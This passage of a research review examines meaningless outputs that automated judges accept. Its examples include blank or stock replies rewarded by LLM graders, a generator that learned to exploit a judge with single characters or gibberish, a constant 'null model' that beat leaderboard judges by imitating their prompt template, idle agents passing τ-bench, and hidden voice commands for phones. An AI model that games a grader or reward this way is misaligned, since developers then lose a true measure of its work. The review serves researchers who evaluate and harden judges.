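The researchers had retrained two of the twelve judges to reject such replies, and the table gives the false positive rates of the other ten. The average covers all 50 combinations of a reply and a question collection, and the worst rate is the highest of the 50.

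| Judge | Average | Worst | Where the worst rate occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | Blank space, AIME |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | Blank space, AIME |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Thought process:", GSM8K; "Solution", AIME |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | "Thought process:", Multi-subject RLVR |
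| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution", MATH |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | Blank space, MATH |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:", AIME |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | Blank space, NaturalReasoning |

Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM are language models fine-tuned for grading. The rest are general-purpose models that followed the grading instructions of Zhao and colleagues.

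Some accounts of this audit exaggerate the results for commercial models. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks, cites rates of up to 80–90% for a group of judges that includes GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4, but none of these three exceeded 58%. The original paper's text also differs from its table. The text gives a rate of up to 35% for GPT-4o with punctuation such as a colon, but in the table GPT-4o reaches 35.9% with a blank space and at most 24.4% with a colon.

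If a judge will be used to train a generator, its highest acceptance rate for any one meaningless reply matters more than its average, because one such reply is enough for the generator to earn rewards. General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" for 87.0% of the AIME questions and "Solution" for 0.1% of them. Its average of 9.7% is lower than GPT-4o's, but a generator that learned to reply "Thought process:" would earn a reward on most of the AIME questions.

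The averages also depend on which replies are on the list. Four of the ten are the same word in different languages, and most judges accepted the Japanese version much less often than the English one. On AIME, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the Japanese version 12.9% of the time and the English version 90.9% of the time. The English phrases came from a training run in which Qwen2.5-72B was the judge, which may have raised its acceptance rate relative to other models. That cannot be the main reason for its high rate, since both LLaMA models accepted more.

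The rates varied just as much between question collections. Averaged over the ten replies, o1's acceptance rate was 17.6% on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K and 0.4% on the competition problems in AIME, whereas Claude 4 Sonnet's was 4.7% and 28.2%. A developer who compared the two judges on only one collection would have preferred the one that did worse on the other.

Most of these judges grade ordinary answers well. Five of the researchers graded 500 answers by hand and compared their majority verdicts with the judges' verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.88 and LLaMA3-70B scored 0.81. On VerifyBench, a public test for judges that work with reference answers, Qwen2.5-72B was right 94.3% of the time and LLaMA3-70B 92.5%. As with reward models, good performance on ordinary answers did not predict how a judge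 would treat an empty one.

### Larger judges, written reasoning and voting

A larger judge is not always harder to fool. Zhao and colleagues compared seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest had the lowest false positive rate, but its agreement with people was only 0.10, so it was useless as a judge. The false positive rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, was low at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

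The researchers suggest that the smallest model only compares strings of text, so it rejects anything that looks different from the reference answer. They suspect that the largest models solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the submitted one. An empty reply would then pass whenever the judge got the problem right. They occasionally saw Claude 4 do this, and leaving the question out of the prompt sharply lowered Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate, especially in mathematics.

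If this explanation is correct, judges should accept more empty replies on easy problems, which they can solve, than on hard ones. GPT-4o, o1 and Qwen2.5-72B did accept far more on GSM8K than on AIME. But Claude 4 Sonnet, the model in which the researchers noticed the behaviour, showed the opposite pattern, so something else must also contribute.

Asking the judge to reason in writing is a common way to make it more careful. Zhao and colleagues had four of the general-purpose models judge each reply five times, writing out their reasoning before each verdict, and took the majority verdict. The average false positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but that of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. The published rates for the LLaMA models imply a fall from 80.6% to about 69% for the larger model and from 76.9% to about 42% for the smaller.

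Even for a single judge, the effect depended on the subject. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 51.4% to 5.3% on Multi-subject RLVR but rose from 87.6% to 95.5% on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 12.8% to 87.6% on GSM8K.

The researchers tested reasoning and voting together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. If a judge's attempts are independent, majority voting makes a mistake rarer when the judge makes it in less than half of attempts, and more common when the judge makes it in more than half. For example, if a judge accepts a certain empty reply in 30% of attempts, the majority of five will accept it 16% of the time. If the judge accepts it in 70% of attempts, the majority will accept it 84% of the time.

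### Verifiers of mathematical answers

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) similarly audited judges for mathematics, which they call verifiers. They also measured a known weakness of hand-written rules, which rejected about 14% of correct answers because of how the answers were written, but almost never accepted a wrong one.

The audit covered 16 models, 471 problems and 13 kinds of worthless answer, such as a lone bracket, gibberish, and text that merely asserts the answer is correct. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, accepted 44.4% of the empty symbols. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 0.4% of them, none of the gibberish, and an average of 1.2% across all 13 kinds. The paper's claim that all judges of this generative type are "highly vulnerable" is therefore too strong. Two versions of xVerify, which give a verdict without writing any reasoning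 first, accepted at most 1.1% of any kind of worthless answer in the main results.

The figures for Qwen2.5-72B are hard to reconcile with those of Zhao and colleagues, who found that the same model accepted a blank space for 70.0% of the MATH questions. The two audits used different problems, symbols and prompts. Huang and colleagues let their general-purpose judges reason before the verdict, while Zhao and colleagues normally asked for a bare YES or NO. Huang and colleagues also describe including the question as an improvement for the fine-tuned judges, which suggests that the general-purpose judges may have graded without it. Nobody appears to have run both prompts on the same problems, so the cause of the discrepancy is uncertain. A false positive rate applies to a model with particular instructions and questions, and may not hold for another prompt.

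Huang and colleagues also used some of these judges in training, so the audit results can be compared with what a generator actually exploited. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for grading, which improved its accuracy on ordinary answers. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, using rules to check each answer and the fine-tuned judge to recheck any that the rules rejected.

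After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply. GPT-4o graded 1,000 answers at each checkpoint as an independent check, and its scores showed no matching improvement and later dropped steeply. Most of the answers that exploited the judge were a single character such as "{" or long, meaningless text. Ordinary training can therefore produce gibberish that a judge accepts, without the scrambling tables that Zhang and colleagues needed in their experiment on reward models, although this judge was small and its weakness may have been unusually easy to find.

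The audit would not have predicted which version of the DeepSeek judge failed in training. The original model accepted 23.6% of empty symbols and 20.8% of gibberish, while the fine-tuned version accepted 29.5% and 10.6%. The original accepted about twice as much gibberish, yet the researchers found no sign of exploitation when they trained a generator against it. They suggest that their generator was not capable enough to find that model's weaknesses. With xVerify, the judge that did better in the audit also held up in training, where the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout.

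### Judges from 2026

The models in both audits date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them. No one appears to have published the same test on the leading models of 2026. Recent studies measure other properties of judges, with mixed results.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares judges under several grading designs. In its basic design, GPT-5.5 graded every item correctly, GPT-5.6 Terra reached 99.6% and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 96.8%. GPT-5.6 Terra fell to 83.5% in the design labelled "Long". Its recorded leniency was zero in both designs, which suggests that its mistakes were rejections of good answers. That is mildly encouraging, but Qwen2.5-72B also graded ordinary answers well and still accepted most empty ones in the audit by Zhao and colleagues.

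In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta tested how often nine leading models change their verdicts when challenged. The models reversed 25–71% of their verdicts after scripted objections and 62–91% when another language model tried to persuade them. These changes nearly always made the verdicts less accurate overall. A generator in training usually gets one verdict on each answer and cannot argue afterwards, but it could learn to put persuasive text in the answer itself.

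*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a testing kit for developers, creates altered versions of existing examples. Some alterations reverse the meaning, which should change the verdict, and others change only the wording, layout or length. Because tests of this kind start from a real answer, a judge could pass them all and still accept a meaningless output such as a single colon.

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), named after the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness, comes closer to the audits of empty replies. It compares judges' decisions on matched items with and without a signal to detect. In a run of 612 requests, a small model wrapped 211 verdicts in formatting marks that the program reading them did not allow. The study counted these separately as invalid. If an audit counted such verdicts as rejections, the judge would look stricter than it is.

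### One reply for every request

Judges also rank chatbots on public leaderboards, where a high position is good publicity. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested three of these leaderboards with a "null model", a program that returns the same text for every request. On AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto, the judge chooses between a chatbot's answer and one from a reference model, while on MT-Bench it gives a score from 1 to 10. The judge for all three was a version of GPT-4 from late 2023.

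Simple constant replies, such as "Pick me!" or paragraphs praising their own accuracy, won fewer than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. The successful reply was much more elaborate. It imitated the layout of the template that presents the two answers to the judge, causing the judge to misidentify the text it was supposed to compare. An automatic search, run on publicly available requests rather than those on the leaderboards, then added a string of fragments that improved the result further.

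The finished reply scored well above the best verified chatbot on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench, and about level with it on Arena-Hard-Auto. The reply was the same for every request and answered none of them, so it is a fooling output. It works by interfering with how the judge reads its instructions, while the single word "Solution" exploits careless grading.

Judges tend to prefer long answers, so the AlpacaEval leaderboard adjusts its results for length. Because the constant reply was short, this adjustment raised its score considerably.

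Zheng and colleagues also tried two simple protections. The first was a filter that rejects text to which a small language model assigns very low probability. With its threshold set to pass every answer from the reference model, the filter also passed the hand-written version of the reply. The second was to keep the judge's original instructions secret and publish only reworded versions. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the judge, a reply developed on reworded instructions still won about nine in ten comparisons under the original ones.

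In October 2024, AlpacaEval's maintainers accepted a contribution by xszheng2020, *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval* (2024), which asked to include the null model's result. This made the problem visible to visitors. There appears to be no record of any of the three leaderboards changing its scoring in response to the paper.

The experiments on Llama 3 judges also show the main limit of auditing with a fixed list of replies. An audit that contained only the hand-written reply would have passed both judges, but the reply's length-adjusted win rate rose sharply after the automatic search added fragments to it. The rate went from 2.9% to 95.4% with the 8-billion-parameter judge and from 0.4% to 95.1% with the 70-billion-parameter judge.

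An audit can establish how many judges share a known weakness, but it can't establish how high a score an optimiser could reach, even with more test questions. For example, if a judge rejects a colon as the answer to all 1,319 questions in GSM8K, it very probably accepts a colon for fewer than 0.23% of questions of that type, but this result doesn't cover other outputs.

Zhao and colleagues also looked beyond their fixed list of replies. They collected about 1.5 million short sentences and words, searched for those closest in meaning to three English replies on the list, and tried six of the matches on GPT-4o. "Let's do this step by step." passed on 50.0% of the GSM8K questions, "Solution:" on 36.6%, and "The solution" on 7.6%. None of the six did better on these questions than the best reply already on the list, but the search was based only on meaning and did not use the judge's verdicts.

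#### Agents that do nothing

Fixed rules can also reward empty outputs. τ-bench tests AI agents in customer-service roles where they must follow company policy. Its scoring program checks whether the company's database ends in the correct state and, for some tasks, whether the agent's messages contain required text. In one task, a customer asks for a refund on a ticket that may be non-refundable. The agent should look up the booking and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, but an agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged.

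An agent that stops immediately leaves the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the scoring program still passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks when run on an empty record. In these cases, the program checks the database correctly but cannot measure whether anyone helped the customer.

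### Machine-made nonsense essays

Essay-scoring software was in use long before LLM judges, and it gave high scores to some meaningless text. These programs can grade 16,000 essays in 20 seconds. They cannot judge an argument directly, so they estimate writing quality from features they can count.

Les Perelman, a retired teacher of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged automated essay grading with a program called BABEL (Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator). According to Engadget's *Essay generator can spew out BS, still get you an 'A'* (2014), the program took less than two seconds to write an essay that could score 90% or better on automated tests. The sentences were grammatical but made no sense together. One began by stating what "privateness" has not been and undoubtedly never will be.

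In *BABEL Generator*, his own account of the project, Perelman writes that the generator's essays consistently received high scores on every platform he and his colleagues tried. These included IntelliMetric, from the company Vantage, and e-rater, from the Educational Testing Service (ETS). ETS used e-rater for one of the two scores given to each essay in the Graduate Record Exam, a graduate school admissions test. People could also have practice essays scored through a website that worked with ETS.

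Perelman designed BABEL to include the features he believed automated graders reward, and it did not adjust its essays in response to e-rater's scores, as a search would. The same kind of nonsense scored well with several companies' products, which suggests a weakness common to the whole approach. But his account describes the results in general terms and comes from a committed opponent of automated grading, so it is better evidence that the weakness existed than of how large it was.

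ETS responded with a detector. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018), a study by three of its researchers, concludes that a scoring system can flag BABEL essays without any adverse effect on a large set of essays written in good faith. It also acknowledges that BABEL is only one way of gaming the system and recommends that developers make their programs measure more of what good writing involves. In December 2023 ETS obtained a patent on the method (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2023, *Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays*). The patent describes a classifier trained on nonsensical computer-generated essays and good-faith ones.

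In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman argues that the BABEL detector "solves a problem that does not exist", because BABEL was a research tool and no student could use it in an exam. He built it to show that students could get a high score on any essay, however incoherent, by inserting the features that e-rater counts. A student who did this by hand would not necessarily produce text that resembles BABEL's.

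The detector blocks one source of nonsense, and ETS claimed no more than that. Perelman's objection concerns the score itself, which a separate detector leaves unchanged. Settling the dispute would require people to write incoherent essays full of the rewarded features and submit them to e-rater with the detector on. Scoring systems have also changed since 2014, so Perelman's results do not show how current ones would treat the original essays.

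### Voice commands that people cannot understand

A fooling output for a speech recogniser is a noise that it transcribes as words. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues created such noises in *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016) to find out whether someone could control a phone without its owner noticing. In their presentation, they describe the sounds as "noise to humans, but speech to devices". They give the example of a command to text a premium-rate number at the owner's expense. Nextgov's *The Demon Voice That Can Control Your Smartphone* (2017) reported that the commands could reach nearby Android phones with Google's voice assistant.

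The attack takes advantage of the first stage of speech recognition. A recogniser of this kind cuts the sound into short slices and reduces each slice to a few numbers, called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which summarise how its energy is spread over different pitches. With common settings, a slice of 25 milliseconds contains 400 measurements, of which the recogniser keeps a summary of 13 numbers. Many different sounds share the same summary. If f is this first stage and x and x′ are two sounds, then

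f(x) = f(x′) implies J(x) = J(x′),

whatever the rest of the recogniser does. A sound can therefore keep everything that the recogniser uses while losing details that people need to understand speech.

Carlini and colleagues made commands under two conditions. In one, they could only play sounds to the recogniser and see how it responded. In the other, they knew its internal workings and could work backwards from the summary to a suitable sound. Listeners then tried to transcribe the commands. They found those from the first condition difficult to understand and those from the second unintelligible.

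Unlike Nguyen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, these researchers used human listeners to test whether their outputs were meaningless. A listener who can't transcribe a command may still hear it once told what it is, but that hardly matters for security, because the phone's owner doesn't know which command to expect.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) notes that the attack that worked backwards from the summary succeeded against systems based only on hidden Markov models, an older statistical technique. Later recognisers rely on neural networks.

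Replacing the recogniser does not remove the weakness if the new one begins with a similar summary. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) reports hidden commands that worked on a wider range of systems than earlier attacks had. The commands were speech distorted with kinds of noise that people find particularly hard to listen through. The paper expresses doubt that more robust machine-learning models would easily stop them. The formula above supports this doubt for sounds with exactly the same summary, because later stages cannot tell those sounds apart. No audit appears to have tested unintelligible commands on the voice assistants of 2026.

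## Experiments with human observers

Carlini and colleagues tested their hidden commands on listeners, but most researchers have assumed that people would find their outputs meaningless. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, called their evolved images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" without testing observers. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, noticed that some of these images seem to make sense once the viewer knows the label, and tested how well people could guess the label.

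### Guessing the judge's label

Zhou and Firestone told paid online participants about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers, then asked them to guess its answers. In the first experiment, they saw 48 patterned images that Nguyen and colleagues had published. Each came with the label AlexNet had given it and a label taken at random from another image in the set. Participants picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They beat chance on 45 of the 48 images, and 98% of participants beat chance overall.

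A crude resemblance might be enough for participants to choose AlexNet's label over a random one, since an orange-yellow blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel even to someone who sees no bagel in it. In the next experiment, the researchers replaced the random label with the one AlexNet ranked second, such as "pretzel" for the bagel image. Even so, 91% of participants tended to choose AlexNet's top label. In two further experiments, participants chose from all 48 labels. One group guessed the machine's answer, and another answered the question "What is this?" About nine in ten participants in each group beat chance.

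Participants did better than chance even with images that looked like static. They saw eight such images, which networks had labelled as objects such as a robin or a centipede. They then read one label at a time, next to five photographs of the object, and picked the image that matched it best. Of the participants, 81% beat chance. They matched each image to its label more often than the 12.5% expected from guessing, and they improved over the eight trials. Zhou and Firestone mention that a very close look may reveal a small object in each image, often near the centre.

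The last three experiments used altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with misleading textures. These all have a recognisable subject, so they are adversarial examples rather than fooling outputs, but the results were similar. The eight experiments had 1,800 participants, and the analysis covered nearly 1,600 of them. The images' creators intended only to fool networks, and Zhou and Firestone did not pick easy cases from the 48 patterned images.

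### How much people agreed with the network

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's results. They objected that the share of participants who beat chance does not show by how much they beat it. Someone who picks from 48 labels at random will match AlexNet on one of the 48 images on average. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted half of the participants with exactly one match as agreeing with AlexNet, and everyone with two or more, so a person with two matches counted as much as a person with 48.

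Dujmović and colleagues calculated how blindfolded participants would do under this rule. The probability of exactly k matches is

C(48, k) × (1/48)ᵏ × (47/48)⁴⁸⁻ᵏ,

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 48. This gives a 37.2% chance of one match and a 26.4% chance of two or more. Half of 37.2% plus 26.4% is 45%, so nearly half of the blindfolded participants would count as agreeing with AlexNet. Under the same rule, 46% of random guessers would pass the test with eight static images.

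Dujmović and colleagues preferred to report mean agreement, the average share of images for which participants chose the network's label.

| Test | Participants above chance | Mean agreement | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, one random alternative | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, AlexNet's second label as the alternative | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
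| Patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static, eight images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with misleading textures | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

With 48 labels to choose from, the average participant matched AlexNet on about five images, and none of the 335 participants matched it on 24 or more. In the static test, participants averaged 2.3 matches out of eight.

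Firestone reviewed the paper by Dujmović and colleagues, and the journal published his comments. He wrote that he and Zhou had only wanted to refute the claim that the images were totally unrecognisable. He compared this to testing whether a diet is totally ineffective. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, the diet has some effect, even if they lose very little. He also pointed out that readers would have assumed a chance level of 50%, so a true level of 45% makes a result near 90% more impressive. According to Firestone, Nguyen had written to him and Zhou that "totally unrecognizable" might have been an overstatement.

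Firestone is right that the reanalysis does not overturn this limited claim, since mean agreement was above chance in all eight experiments. But the claim could be true whether or not people saw the objects.

### Ruling out labels and seeing objects

People can often pick the right label without seeing the object in the image, by ruling out labels that fit worse. The two-label and 48-label tests used the same patterned images, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how participants chose labels.

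The results do not fit the idea that participants saw the object in some images and guessed on the rest. If they saw it in a share s of the images, they would be right in s + (1 − s)/2 of cases with two labels, so the observed 74.2% implies that s is 48%. They would then have been right at least 48% of the time with 48 labels, but they were right only 10% of the time.

Suppose instead that participants saw no objects but had a 48% chance of ruling out each wrong label. They would also score 74.2% with two labels. With 48 labels, about 24 wrong ones would remain on average, and guessing among these and the right label would succeed about 4% of the time. The observed 10% is much closer to 4% than to 48%, which suggests that participants mostly ruled labels out and saw the object in only a few images.

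The calculation probably underestimates what people saw, because the long list made the task harder. Firestone noted that participants often answered within a few seconds, too quickly to have read all 48 labels. Still, when Dujmović and colleagues looked at individual images, they found that agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48. A few others depict the labelled object, such as one that looks like a chain-link fence. Some have features that allow an educated guess, like the repeated rectangles in the image labelled as a computer keyboard. For at least three quarters of the images, AlexNet's label was not the most popular answer.

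Zhou and Firestone thought it unlikely that participants truly recognised most of the images, or could easily have named the objects without a list. They distinguished between looking like something and looking to be that thing. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without anyone mistaking it for one. Neither the classifier nor the participants could express this difference, because both had to pick one of the labels they were given.

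The comparison is fair in that both people and AlexNet had to choose from a list of labels. However, AlexNet was more than 99% confident in its label with 999 alternatives available, while people's agreement with it fell sharply once they had 47. Choosing from a list that contains the label is easier than saying what an image shows without one, so failure is strong evidence that the image has no recognisable content, but success does not prove that it has any.

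### Harder lists and new images

Dujmović and colleagues ran five experiments of their own, each with about 200 participants. The first used ten of the patterned images with four labels each, so chance was 25%. When the alternatives were random labels from the original set, participants chose AlexNet's label 49.8% of the time. When the researchers picked alternatives that shared a visible feature with the image, the rate fell to 28.5%. For example, the labels for an image with a bright orange curve were "volcano" (AlexNet's label), "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

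Firestone objected that the researchers had chosen labels they thought fit, and then found that other people agreed. He also pointed out that 28.5% is significantly above chance. His objection matters to whether the images contain any clue to the label. But people would recognise a clear photograph of a volcano even if "table lamp" were on the list, so the result is good evidence that most participants did not see a volcano.

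The choice of image mattered just as much. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five images for each label, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which looked most and least like the labelled object. They then tested new participants with random alternatives. Agreement was well above chance for the images rated most like the object and below chance for those rated least like it, although networks were equally confident about both. *Humans Cannot Decipher Adversarial Images* (2019), an earlier conference paper from the same group, had also found that agreement could range from well below to well above chance. Firestone replied that he and Zhou had expected such a mixture, and that an unbiased sample would show what the search usually produces.

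Participants chose from ten labels and agreed with the network on about 26% of images evolved against an ImageNet classifier. For images evolved against a digit classifier, their agreement was only slightly above the 10% chance level for patterned images and at chance for images that looked like static.

Dujmović and colleagues also used gradient ascent to make new static images that AlexNet or ResNet-18, another ImageNet classifier, labelled with more than 99% confidence. Participants saw three of these images with five photographs of an object and had to say which of the three contained that object. They did no better than chance for either network, and no individual image had agreement significantly above chance. Firestone called this the most interesting part of the paper and accepted that it showed chance-level performance. It is the clearest evidence from human observers that a classifier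 can be almost certain about an image in which people cannot find the labelled object.

Zhou and Firestone predicted that visible noise will tend to look to people like its target if it also fools other networks. The last experiment by Dujmović and colleagues bears on this prediction. They selected 20 evolved images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. Before the test, 20 people suggested three names for each image, and the researchers used these to choose competing labels. Participants then picked the networks' label less often than chance. A randomly chosen pair of networks agreed on more than 90% of the images, but a network and a person agreed on only about 10%.

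This result shows that agreement among networks does not guarantee that people will see the same thing. It is weaker evidence against the prediction itself, because one of the researchers had first removed images that showed the labelled object, which are the images to expect if Zhou and Firestone's proposal is correct.

### The limits of eyesight and transcription

Firestone suspected that people fail with the new static because of their eyesight, not because they categorise objects differently from networks. A network receives the exact value of every pixel, while people view the image on a screen. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) offers some support for this. The researchers took the early stages of human vision into account when they altered photographs to fool several networks, and the alterations also influenced people who saw the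 photographs only briefly. The effect was small, with people's accuracy falling by less than ten percentage points, according to Dujmović and colleagues.

Dujmović and colleagues doubt that the limits of human eyesight are the main reason people cannot interpret some of these images. The same evolutionary search produced both images that people could match to the network's labels and images that they could not. Networks also make mistakes when an object's colour or pose changes in ways that people can see. These arguments are stronger for patterned images than for fine static. The cause matters little to a developer who relies on a judge, because static that people cannot interpret is useless to people whether the limit is in their eyes or their brains.

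Firestone argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that people and machines may perform differently because of superficial constraints rather than different underlying abilities. A fair comparison should therefore put both under similar constraints.

In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) tested sounds that speech recognisers accept as commands but that people reportedly hear as noise. They ran five experiments with tasks easier than transcription. People who could not freely transcribe the sounds could still tell them from closely matched sounds that were not speech, finish common phrases that began in the distorted speech, and solve simple sums posed in it. So a failed transcription, as in the tests by Carlini and colleagues, does not prove that a listener hears nothing meaningful.

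### Model metamers

Researchers can also produce meaningless inputs without trying to raise a judge's score. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues started with a natural image or sound and searched for a different one that had the same effect inside a network. In research on human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same, such as two mixtures of light that people see as the same colour. A model metamer is the equivalent for a network.

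To make one, the researchers choose a stage of the network, which is one of the steps through which it processes an input. Let f(x) be the activations at that stage, meaning the list of numbers that the network computes there. The researchers record f(x₀) for a natural input x₀. They then start from random noise x and change it step by step, with the network fixed, until

f(x) ≈ f(x₀).

As with the hidden voice commands, later stages receive almost the same numbers for both inputs, so the network normally gives them the same label. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if it got the same label as the original and its activations matched the original's far more closely than the activations of two random natural inputs match each other.

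About 20 people took part in each experiment. For images, they chose from 16 broad categories, so chance was 6.25%. They could recognise metamers made from early stages of the networks, as these closely resembled the originals. Recognition fell at later stages and came close to chance at the latest ones, where many metamers looked like noise. The pattern was the same for all ten image networks, including five trained on larger collections.

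The sound experiments used two networks trained to recognise spoken words. Participants heard two-second clips and named the word in the middle, choosing from 793 possibilities. They also recognised far fewer words in metamers from the networks' late stages, which sounded like noise.

Late-stage metamers of this kind are fooling outputs, because the network gives them the label of a real photograph or word and people cannot identify them. Unlike the evolved images, they do not need an unusually high score, since a network can give a meaningless image the same confidence as the photograph the researchers made it from.

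Feather and colleagues tested whether changes to the networks would make the metamers easier to recognise. The metamers remained hard to recognise after training without category labels and after training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape. Adversarial training, in which a network learns to give the correct label to inputs altered to fool it, made the metamers much more recognisable. Random alterations of the same size did not have this effect. For sound, altering the network's internal map of pitch and time worked better than altering the recording.

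Many networks reduce an image's resolution without first filtering out fine detail, which can create false patterns. A version of AlexNet designed to reduce this problem also had more recognisable metamers at its middle stages, but those at its last stages improved little. In every network tested, late-stage metamers remained less recognisable than natural images or sounds.

Resistance to adversarial examples poorly predicted how recognisable a network's metamers were to people. A second modified AlexNet was about equally resistant, but its metamers were much harder to recognise. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the two properties were not significantly correlated. They can differ because resistance requires a network to give the same label to inputs that look the same to people, while recognisable metamers require the converse, that inputs the network treats alike also look alike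 to people.

Like people, other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard network. Across stages and networks, the metamers that people recognised were usually those that other networks recognised. Feather and colleagues conclude that the metamers often reflect quirks of a single network. The late-stage failures support this conclusion, but the correlation partly reflects early-stage metamers, which nearly all people and networks can recognise because they resemble the originals.

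The researchers could not make metamers for people in the same way, because they cannot read out and match a person's brain activity in such detail. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) used people's answers to search for them instead. Their program altered a photograph along directions taken from an adversarially trained network. Eight participants saw the original and the altered version for a fifth of a second each, then saw one of them again and said which it was. The program made the alteration smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake. This process settles where participants have a 50% chance of giving two correct answers in a row, which means they are right about 71% of the time (p² = 0.5).

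People needed larger changes to notice a difference in features from the network's first layer than in those from its later layers. Kamao and colleagues conclude that early processing in this network matches human vision less well than later processing. Feather and colleagues found the greatest divergence at late stages, but the results may not conflict, because Kamao and colleagues tested whether people notice changes in a photograph, while Feather and colleagues tested whether people recognise images made from noise. The newer experiment, by Kamao and colleagues, also covers only texture-like features from one network.

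The result gives limited support to Firestone's point about eyesight, because people missed changes in simple features that the network registered. But participants had to view the photographs with their peripheral vision, which is less sharp, whereas people in the fooling-image experiments could look directly at the images.

### Text that models can use

Language models can draw information from text that looks like gibberish. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, started from an ordinary sentence S and searched for a noisy version x from which models could reconstruct it:

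x* = argmax over x of the sum of log P(S | x, t).

P is the probability that a model writes S when given x and an instruction t, such as a request to translate x into plain language. The sum covers several instructions and two 7-billion-parameter models. The search began with the sentence's words in random order, mixed with exclamation marks, and replaced one token at a time.

The researchers then gave these texts to five models that had played no part in the search and asked questions about them. One set of texts stated facts about invented people and things, so the models could not answer from memory. They answered 80% of these questions correctly, compared with 98% when given the original sentences and 54% when given the shuffled words and exclamation marks the search had started from. On simple arithmetic problems, they scored 54% with the search's texts, 88% with the originals and 27%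 with the starting text. The search had therefore made the scrambled text more useful to these models.

Duan and colleagues describe these texts as incomprehensible to humans, but this is less certain because their main experiments did not include human readers. In one example, the noisy version of an arithmetic problem about a girl who collects starfish still contains "starfish", "seastar", "arms" and all the numbers, mixed with scraps of code. A patient reader might partly understand it, especially if given a question that narrowed the possibilities.

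The models also seem to rely on words left over from the original sentence. Duan and colleagues removed one token at a time and measured how much the model's internal response changed. Removing an original word usually changed it most. When the researchers excluded the original words from the search, the results were much worse. The noisy texts are therefore partly disordered lists of keywords rather than an entirely separate language.

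Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned three models on a thousand pairs of instructions and answers, with the instructions replaced by noisy versions. These models won 49.7% of comparisons with models trained on the plain instructions (50% would mean equal quality). The near-tie is less striking because the answers remained in plain language, and a model can learn a good deal from answers alone. On a general benchmark, the smallest model scored 0.557 after training with plain instructions, 0.547 with noisy ones and 0.516 with none. The gap between noisy instructions and none was wider for the largest model, which scored 0.760, 0.748 and 0.631 respectively.

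Models can also improve at reading such text. After training on noisy arithmetic problems, four models solved an average of 31.8% of new noisy problems, compared with 20.6% after training on plain ones.

These findings show that a text can contain information for a language model even if a person sees only noise. "Meaningless" is therefore best understood as meaningless to people, because that is what matters when a judge stands in for them. For example, a person who asked for a bedtime story can't use one that only language models can decode.

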